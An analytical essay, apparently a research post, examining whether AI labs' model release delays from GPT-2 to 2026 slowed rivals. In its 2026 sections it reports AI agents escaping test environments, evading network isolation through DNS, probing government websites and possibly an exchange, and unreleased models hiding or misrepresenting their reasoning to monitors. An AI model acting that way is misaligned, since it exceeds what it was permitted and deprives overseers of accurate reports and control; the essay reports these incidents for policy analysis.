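There are too few cases to settle the question statistically either. If each rival were as likely to speed up as to slow down, all five would move in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6 per cent, so even that result would miss the usual 5 per cent standard for significance. The cases also overlap, since three of the five involve the same three companies over the same winter. The public mostly hears about the delays that labs choose to mention.

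### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights, and released them over nine months in 2019.

| Date | Largest public version | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withheld the rest for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model this strong |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
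| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger models since August |

OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, but it acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

Some groups did hold back. In its six-month review, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model. OpenAI had an interest in reporting that others followed its example, but these groups announced their decisions themselves. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as "equivalent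 in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2", and this choice of size is especially good evidence of a link to OpenAI's example.

The best answer to the fourth and fifth questions comes from Connor Leahy, a student who announced a plan, changed it and explained why in writing. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he described training his own copy of the largest model, which he planned to publish. After many people argued with him about it, he announced in *Addendum* that he would not, partly because releasing it would undermine his message. However, his copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version that OpenAI had released in February. Leahy thought someone might still save computing power by using it as a starting point, but keeping it private probably made little practical difference.

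Within days of the August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a copy of the withheld 1.5-billion-parameter model (*OpenGPT-2*) that predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling did the replication with about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. They argued that plenty of others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's hold therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, though OpenAI withheld its own version for another two and a half months.

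Nobody appears to have slowed down training. By August 2019, Nvidia had trained a model with GPT-2's design and 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2. Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September.

Outsiders could check more of this restraint claim than of most later ones. OpenAI published a technical paper and about 250,000 sample outputs for each version and setting. Four research organisations began studying the full model in August, and anyone could download it from November. OpenAI had published the weights of its previous model in 2018, so releasing this one would have been its normal practice. It gave its reason for holding the model back on the first day, and it had predicted in its charter nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. How OpenAI's own staff used the full model while it was withheld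 was the main thing outsiders couldn't check.

It is unclear whether the caution was justified. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The Decoder reports that Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought in 2019 that the staged release achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. For years, few labs followed it. Most tested a model, added safeguards and then released it, until Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026. Stability AI did begin with limited access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

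### Meena and LaMDA

Google held back its chatbots for much longer. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and said they would not offer a public demonstration yet because safety and bias were difficult to deal with. Three months later, Facebook published the weights of its own chatbot, BlenderBot. Facebook's researchers had compared BlenderBot's conversations with those Google had published from Meena, and 75 per cent of their judges said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot.

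Google's published conversations gave Facebook a point of comparison, but nothing suggests that they changed Facebook's launch date. Facebook could hardly have started and finished the project in response to Meena in three months.

Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let small groups of the public try a restricted version from August 2022. According to The Wall Street Journal, two of the researchers behind the chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release and left in frustration in 2021. They founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. Google's caution helped create a competitor. The founders' frustration is better evidence of this than the dates alone, because it links the delay to the new company.

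Google's delay didn't visibly slow OpenAI either. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 five months after Google described Meena, and launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to respond. Google had kept LaMDA mostly internal for 18 months, but it announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT launched. It opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

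In this case, a launch clearly sped up a rival, which gives some indirect support for holding models back. But holding back helps only until another lab with a similar model launches, and Google had no agreement with OpenAI to prevent that.

Google's papers showed at the time that both chatbots existed, and the published conversations gave some idea of their quality, though Google had chosen them. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, published a long exchange with LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. This gave outsiders evidence that Google had not selected, although Lemoine had edited it.

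Google's motives are harder to establish. It cited safety and bias in 2020. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. Google also had a search business that a chatbot might damage. Any of these could have been enough to keep LaMDA off the market, and no public record shows which one did.

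### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. It said in the announcement that it had spent six months aligning the model before the launch. In the system card, a document describing the model's risks, it said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvement. Eight months before the launch was mid-July, so some of that work presumably began before training ended.

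OpenAI said it delayed GPT-4 partly because releasing it might speed up the race. It had asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra six months, and said it had learned from recent releases that the effect of a quiet launch could be limited. The forecasts aren't evidence of what rivals did, but this is a rare case of a lab trying to estimate the effect in advance.

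Rivals had little chance to respond to the delay because OpenAI didn't announce it. They heard rumours about GPT-4, but learned only at the launch when training had ended. Google took until February 2024, and Anthropic until March, to release models that most people considered comparable. No available evidence suggests that either would have trained or released anything at a different time if GPT-4 had come out in autumn 2022.

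It is also unclear how much of the seven months was due to restraint. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-4 early that year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters article from June 2026, says that officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If March was the original plan, the model came out on time. OpenAI might still have chosen a later date for safety, but the evidence would be in its planning records from the summer of 2022, which it has not published.

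GPT-4 also reached the public before its official release on 14 March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February and confirmed five weeks later that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4. Within days of the launch, users had published conversations in which the chatbot threatened or insulted them, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. An auditor certifying that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until 14 March would have had to disclose its earlier use in Bing.

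Outsiders could verify almost nothing about the claim during the delay. Afterwards, in March 2023, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates wrote that he had watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions correctly the previous September. He was close to OpenAI's largest investor and was writing after the launch, but his account supports the claim that a strong model existed months earlier. More than 50 experts had also tested early versions for OpenAI, so many people outside the company could have contradicted a false date.

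### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic explained its delay in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude. The company said it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a rival's release prompted its own.

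According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in 2026 that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He believed the delay had probably given the world a few more months. He also called the decision to delay very expensive and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

At the Council on Foreign Relations he had instead mentioned doubts about the model's safety, though he may have had both reasons. He put the delay at about six months there, which is shorter than the ten months from spring 2022 to March 2023, but Anthropic would have needed some of that time to turn a trained model into a product. Only records from 2022 could show which motive mattered more and when Anthropic would otherwise have launched.

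#### The rumours that reached OpenAI

Critics have long suspected that the chatbot Anthropic was holding back still hastened the launch of ChatGPT. In 2023 this was mostly conjecture, but there is now better evidence. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had been working on a chat assistant and had at one point considered launching it in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

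The New York Times had reported much of this in February 2023. Its sources also described a sudden order in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks, and said some executives feared that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The sources didn't name Anthropic. Together, the two reports make it probable that OpenAI launched early because of competition, and reasonably likely that Anthropic was the competitor it had in mind. But the sources are anonymous, Reuters published more than three years after the events, and an idea that officials "considered" is weaker evidence than a fixed launch plan would be.

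If the reports are right, holding Claude back may have delayed the race, and the rumours may have made that delay much shorter. If we use Amodei's figure of six months and assume that Anthropic would otherwise have started the race by launching Claude in mid-September 2022, holding it back delayed the race by 11 weeks, until ChatGPT appeared. If Altman had never heard the rumours and OpenAI had waited until March, the delay would have been 26 weeks. On these assumptions, the rumours made the race start 15 weeks earlier.

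The 11 weeks are close to Amodei's "few months", but that figure holds only if Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. Anthropic was a small, little-known company, and it might have launched Claude quietly to business customers. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI. The consumer lead that Anthropic lost is also weak evidence of how much it was willing to sacrifice, because nobody knew in mid-2022 how valuable that lead would be.

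A credible claim of restraint might have affected when OpenAI launched. Anthropic was silent about its plans, so OpenAI had to guess, and it apparently hurried because it believed that Anthropic was about to launch. If Anthropic had publicly promised in the summer of 2022 not to be first, and had let an outsider confirm that it had no launch planned, Altman would have had less reason to rush, though he might also have seen an opportunity to launch unopposed.

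#### What outsiders knew

Anthropic made no claim of restraint during the delay, so the public had none to verify. The public did have some evidence of the capability, because in April 2022 Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The paper proves that Anthropic had a working chatbot of this general kind by then, but doesn't show how close it was to the Claude of 2023. OpenAI therefore didn't need a rumour to know that Anthropic could build one. The November rumour presumably added that a product might be close.

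In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published "Decoding Intentions", a study of how governments and companies can signal their intentions about AI. The study treated the delay as a costly signal of restraint, but pointed out that Anthropic's explanation in March was in the middle of a long document, where hardly anyone noticed it. The signal couldn't persuade rivals to slow down if they missed it.

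### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its products. But when it described the system publicly in March 2024, it withheld the cloning feature from general customers because of the risk of misuse. In January, an automated phone call imitating President Biden had already told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Only a small group of partners could use the cloning feature, and they had to get the consent of anyone whose voice they copied.

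Unusually, there is some direct evidence that OpenAI had planned a wider release. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that it had seen a draft announcement for a launch on 7 March 2024. The draft offered the feature to as many as 100 trusted developers and listed prices. OpenAI postponed the launch at the last minute and announced the smaller preview three weeks later. A year after that, it still had not made the feature generally available. The draft supports the claim that OpenAI would otherwise have gone ahead with at least a limited launch, and the prices make it less likely that this was only a publicity exercise. It doesn't show that safety was the only reason for the change.

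Rivals had matched the capability before OpenAI announced its restraint. ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, 14 months earlier. Within about a week people were using it to make celebrities appear to say hateful things, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. ElevenLabs kept growing after OpenAI's decision, and by January 2025 investors valued it at $3.3 billion. In March 2025, the testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical way to make sure the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

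Microsoft also withheld its VALL-E voice system in January 2023, and Meta withheld Voicebox that June, both citing possible misuse. Both companies decided this before OpenAI said anything about Voice Engine, so they can't have been following a norm set by OpenAI, even though their similar behavior might suggest it.

This restraint claim was fairly easy to check. Any customer could confirm that OpenAI didn't sell the feature, and the partners could confirm that it worked. But the only evidence for the development date of late 2022 is OpenAI's own statement. The company also never claimed to have stopped using the underlying technology, which ran in its products the whole time.

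### The five cases compared

| Case | Ready and released | When a rival matched it | Evidence that a rival changed its plans | What outsiders could verify at the time | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | By February 2019; fully released November 2019 | August 2019 | Leahy's public change of mind; AI21's choice of size | Most of the claim, except internal use | A few groups limited their releases; no sign of slower training |
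| Meena and LaMDA | January 2020 and May 2021; Bard opened March 2023 | April 2020 for Meena; November 2022 for LaMDA | Two researchers left to found a competitor | That the chatbots existed, and roughly how good they were | No sign of slowing; one new rival |
| GPT-4 | August 2022; March 2023 | Early 2024 | None found | Almost nothing | None found |
| Claude | Spring 2022; March 2023 | November 2022 | OpenAI reportedly brought its chatbot forward | That Anthropic had some kind of chatbot | Rumours of the model probably sped OpenAI up; the delay itself may have gained some weeks |
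| Voice Engine | Late 2022; cloning not generally available by March 2025 | January 2023 | None found | That the feature worked and was not on sale | None found |

None of these cases provides good evidence that a leading lab trained or released a model later because a competitor had held one back. GPT-2 comes closest, but the groups that followed OpenAI's example were small or already sympathetic, and they were cautious only about what they published. The best evidence of a large effect is of labs speeding up in response to rivals. Google hurried after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and OpenAI had probably hurried that launch because it expected one from Anthropic.

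These years were a poor test of whether proof of restraint can work. OpenAI and Anthropic told nobody that they were holding back GPT-4 and Claude until shortly before release, and rivals were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI decided against doing so. GPT-2 was the only case in which a lab announced its restraint at the start, gave outsiders a good deal of evidence, and held back something that others had not yet released. It was also the only case in which anyone is known to have followed the lab's example.

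## The delays of 2026 and what rivals did

In 2026, labs announced some delays while they were still going on, so rivals had time to respond. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI paused work on Astra in August. In November, Axios reported that both companies had far stronger models they hadn't released. The five questions about dates and motives apply to each case.

### Claude Mythos Preview

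Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The model existed by March, when news of it leaked, but the public doesn't know when Anthropic finished it.

Anthropic kept models of Mythos's class off general sale for nine weeks and held back their full hacking ability for at least four months. It put Claude Fable 5, a model of that class, on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Fable 5's safeguards still kept ordinary customers from freely using the hacking ability that had worried Anthropic. In August, MacRumors (2026) described Mythos as limited to selected companies, including Apple.

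Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. The blogger thezvi covered the order in *AI #173* under the heading "White House Pauses AI Deployment". An auditor shouldn't credit Anthropic with restraint for any day of that suspension.

#### When rivals caught up

Hacking involves several abilities, so it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was still about four months behind in exploit development. That month, TechRadar wrote that many people thought the "now-banned Fable" was ahead of OpenAI's models in several areas. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. By 1 September, OpenAI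 had concluded that Astra met its definition of Critical hacking ability.

OpenAI therefore probably had comparable ability by July and very likely by August. It put GPT-5.6 on sale three months, and Astra five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both had safeguards against misuse.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April. On that estimate, the trend would have reached the same level around November, but OpenAI reached it by early September. This is weak evidence because the estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI slowed down.

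Public evidence doesn't establish a date for Google or the Chinese labs. Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge, told Muncaster in August that open-weight models already had similar abilities, but he sells protection against such attacks and cited no test results. Constantin reported that open models had also escaped from their test environments, which shows some hacking ability but not that it equals Mythos Preview's. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a model it had recently released had broken into someone else's computer system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). That incident doesn't show that the model equals Mythos Preview either.

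#### The release that moved

One rival release was delayed during these months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, weeks later than planned, because the US government had raised concerns about cybersecurity. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported the postponement. Unlike most of the other cases, this one has an earlier plan and a public explanation for the change, but the explanation is government pressure rather than Anthropic's example.

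Anthropic's hold could have contributed indirectly. Its warnings about Mythos Preview may have made officials more worried about hacking before they pressured OpenAI. No public record shows that the warnings had this effect, and officials could have reached the same view from their own tests.

Project Glasswing may also have influenced how rivals released their models. When OpenAI launched Astra, it first gave advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme, an arrangement much like Glasswing. However, OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies may have separately ended up selling everyone a model with safeguards and offering the full ability to a few. No available evidence shows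 OpenAI, Google or a Chinese lab citing Anthropic's hold as a reason for its own timing.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it didn't

OpenAI's summer 2026 pause consisted of several overlapping pauses with different causes. The table also includes the September pause because OpenAI's later statements refer to it.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Other research; OpenAI soon restored a limited, safer way to execute code |
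| Late July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, including some Astra training | OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls | Work on Astra that did |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| From late September, with no published end date | Training and testing of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |

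OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause on 18 August in a statement that also discussed Astra's hacking ability, so it is easy to mistake the pause's cause and timing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, tied the pause to the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to late July. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the attack, it ended on 3 August, four days before the company said anything about Astra. Even if it began on 31 July, it was over by 14 August. Rivals therefore learned of the pause only after it had ended, too late to match it.

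The pause OpenAI announced on 7 August also covered only the internal activities that fell short of its new controls, not all work on Astra. Eleven days later OpenAI said that some Astra training and tests met the requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. The company gave no figure for how much of its computing had stopped. A rival deciding how to respond would have learned more from the share of Astra's usual chip-hours that OpenAI had given up than from the word "pause".

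The two statements about the big training run are slightly inconsistent. On 18 August OpenAI's "largest planned" run was on hold, and the word "planned" suggests that it hadn't begun. On 1 September OpenAI said it had "restarted" a large run on 28 August. These are probably the same run, described loosely. If so, OpenAI held it for at least ten days, and for at most 39 if the hold began when the Hugging Face attack was discovered.

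OpenAI also said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. Holding them back can't have delayed the first version, though it may have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

#### How late Astra was

On 7 August Altman said OpenAI needed "a little longer" to make Astra generally available safely. Fortune (2026) reported that the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began a few days before OpenAI published two blog posts on 6 September. So customers got the model about four weeks after the announcement.

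The pause may not have delayed the release by four weeks. Axios reported on 7 August that the release timing was unclear, and OpenAI published no original launch date. If OpenAI had always planned to launch on 1 September, the pause delayed customers' access by a few days at most.

OpenAI's test results give some evidence of what it did with the time. In tests of whether a model can be tricked into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This supports OpenAI's stated concern, since a company that merely needed more chips would have had less reason to produce these results. But OpenAI compared Astra with an older model, not with Astra as it stood in early August, so the results don't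 show how much the delay improved it.

Limiting Astra's strongest hacking tools also had a commercial cost, because it kept paying cybersecurity customers waiting. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. But the restriction could also have helped sales, since exclusive previews are a common way to sell software.

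#### Who confirmed it

The closest thing to outside confirmation came from an unnamed White House official, who told Axios on 7 August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official's statement supports the claim that OpenAI meant to release Astra and told an outsider about the delay at the time. The official didn't say that any training had stopped, and nothing suggests that the administration checked.

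In October, METR reported an outside test of OpenAI's monitoring. The test helps show that the monitoring existed, but not which jobs OpenAI's chips ran in August. No available evidence shows that anyone outside the company confirmed the training pauses. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills, told Muncaster that labs had shown "again and again" that outsiders couldn't count on them to do the right thing on their own. He wanted meaningful oversight.

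### Anthropic's response to the Astra pause

Anthropic, OpenAI's most important rival, explicitly declined to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic considered its own guardrails good enough to prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. All the leading labs had adopted the word "pacing". OpenAI and Anthropic were already slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

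Anthropic thought that the two companies faced different risks and didn't say that it doubted OpenAI, so better evidence of OpenAI's pause would probably not have changed its mind. METR's October review gave little support to Anthropic's confidence in its own safeguards.

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes a slowdown at Anthropic around this time, in which the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. If this is right, it is the closest thing to a matching pause in 2026. But the newspaper gave no date or source for these measures, and it presented them as a response to Anthropic's own incidents. A review of more than 141,000 of Anthropic's hacking tests had found three cases in which Claude models escaped from their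 test environments. Because OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents that summer, both may have slowed down without either following the other.

The scores Kaplan later published show no slowdown at Anthropic, whose unreleased September model scored six points higher than its August one. But much of the work on the September model may have come before OpenAI's announcement, so the scores can't rule out a brief pause.

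### OpenAI's second pause

Curi and colleagues reported OpenAI's call for a slowdown on September 9, and Siddiqui reported Altman's talk of a joint pause on September 11. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out on September 12, and Altman endorsed it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported Altman's view that focusing more on safety would have a downside but be worth it. Since OpenAI had raised the idea first, Altman's endorsement doesn't show that Amodei persuaded him.

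On 25 September, within two weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, but it attributed the pause to a security failure. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access had found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others.

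This pause went further than the August one. Kahn reports that Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that OpenAI had stopped all inference for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so staff apparently couldn't use these models at all for a time. 北京商报 described a slightly narrower halt, covering only inference that used tools. In both accounts, OpenAI restricted internal use as well as training, which few labs have claimed to do.

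The pause also suggests that the monitoring OpenAI added over the summer worked, although the new barriers had failed. In August OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. 北京商报 reports that in September the alert came within 15 minutes of the incident and reached human reviewers three minutes later.

OpenAI also decided not to resume the training run that had produced the agent, and to start a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. Abandoning the old run was a real sacrifice if it was far along, but OpenAI didn't say how much computing it discarded. No available evidence shows that OpenAI also called off a product release in late September.

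Two months later, according to Constantin, Altman and Brockman said this pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They used it to argue that labs need common rules so that careful ones don't fall behind, which gave them a reason to emphasize the harm to OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI had announced conditions for restarting but no date, so a reader can't tell whether it lost a week of training or a month. The company's records would show when training resumed on the chips and what they were used for in the meantime.

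Outsiders sometimes catch activity that a lab hasn't announced. Kahn reports that the research group Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. Agents that reach the internet can leave traces, so a lab that secretly kept testing them during a pause would run some risk of exposure, but a training run that stays inside the data centre leaves no such traces.

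No other leading lab is known to have stopped training in response. President Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said the country was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.

### The models reported in November

On 24 November Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Employees at both companies doubted the models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

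Anonymous sources can't establish how strong a model is, but there was other evidence. The Claude model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research version, and Anthropic's own index scores later put its best internal model about six months ahead of its best public one. Whether a six-month lead counts as "far more powerful" is subjective, and the sources may have meant particular skills.

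OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, but did not name a model or a date. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither statement is yet a restraint claim, because neither company said it had planned to launch a particular model in November and had decided against it. Without such a plan, outsiders cannot tell an unfinished model from one that a lab has held back.

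Six days later, Amodei gave details of a pretraining delay. He moved the start of Anthropic's next model from November to January. This was probably the delay the spokesperson meant, although the spokesperson described the model as a recent one. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei also wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the Chinese labs kept going and the delay pushed back Anthropic's next launch by the full six weeks, it would shrink a lead of that size by 12 to 23 per cent.

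OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's announcement, "mere hours" later according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The proposal is unlikely to have been a reply, since Pachocki had put forward its main idea eight days before, and by then Anthropic had probably already decided on its delay. OpenAI did not offer to match the delay, and Altman and Brockman said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

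By 5 December, five days after Anthropic's announcement, no rival was known to have moved a training date because of it. That is far too soon to judge, since companies plan large training runs months ahead and rarely publish their schedules.

### Why internal use is only partial restraint

Keeping a model from the public prevents some harms. Criminals can't buy access to it, and rivals can't train cheaper models on its answers. Rivals also don't lose customers to it, so they have less reason to rush. But the lab can still use the model to get ahead, and the model can still do damage.

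The most important internal use is research. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Much of that output may be routine or wrong, so it doesn't measure progress, but even a modest gain adds up. Suppose Lab A's withheld model makes its research 20 per cent faster. Over the 183-day hold, the lab would do about 220 days' worth of research, and the 37-day gain would almost cancel a six-week training delay. The lab would appear to customers to have waited half a year, even though it had moved more than a month further ahead of a rival.

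A model can also cause harm without being released, as Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test acted on the internet without permission, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Thieves could also steal a withheld model, which is why Amodei cited protecting the weights as a main reason for his company's delay.

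Yet a lab that banned all internal use might learn less about the dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. thezvi praised the company for pausing and for explaining the episode in detail, but thought the underlying problem remained because the model would still get round its restrictions to finish a task.

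So labs need more exact terms than "held back". A lab could say whether, and for how long, it has withheld a model from each of three uses: by customers, by its product teams and in research on the next model. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for such research is a small example. If the company kept a model from the public for six months, the 14-day wait would cover about 8 per cent of that time.

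### Which dates moved

Many executives spoke in favour of slowing down in 2026, but far fewer dates changed. The table lists the main changes and the reason on record for each.

| Change | Reason given | Sign that a rival's restraint caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general sale, April | The model's hacking ability | None |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June | A government order | None |
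| OpenAI postpones GPT-5.6 until July | The government's concerns about hacking | Only a possible indirect one, if Anthropic's warnings had alarmed officials |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, late July | The Hugging Face break-in | None |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | A rule in its own framework | None; the framework dates from 2023 |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | An agent's escape | Altman had endorsed pacing two weeks earlier |
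| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Higher standards for security and alignment | OpenAI had paused twice, but Anthropic is not known to have cited this |

Accidents, governments and the labs' own rules explain nearly all of the changes. Anthropic's November delay is the most open to another explanation, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. By then OpenAI had paused training twice and survived, which may have made a delay easier for Anthropic's managers to accept. They might also have delayed if OpenAI had never paused.

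The public record is also a poor guide to whether a lab delayed in response to a rival. A lab that quietly moved a launch from May to July because its competitor was waiting would leave no public trace, whereas a rushed launch would be noticed at once. The subscribers' antitrust suit of 18 September has also given labs a legal reason to keep quiet, since an executive who publicly attributed a delay to a competitor's delay would give the plaintiffs evidence.
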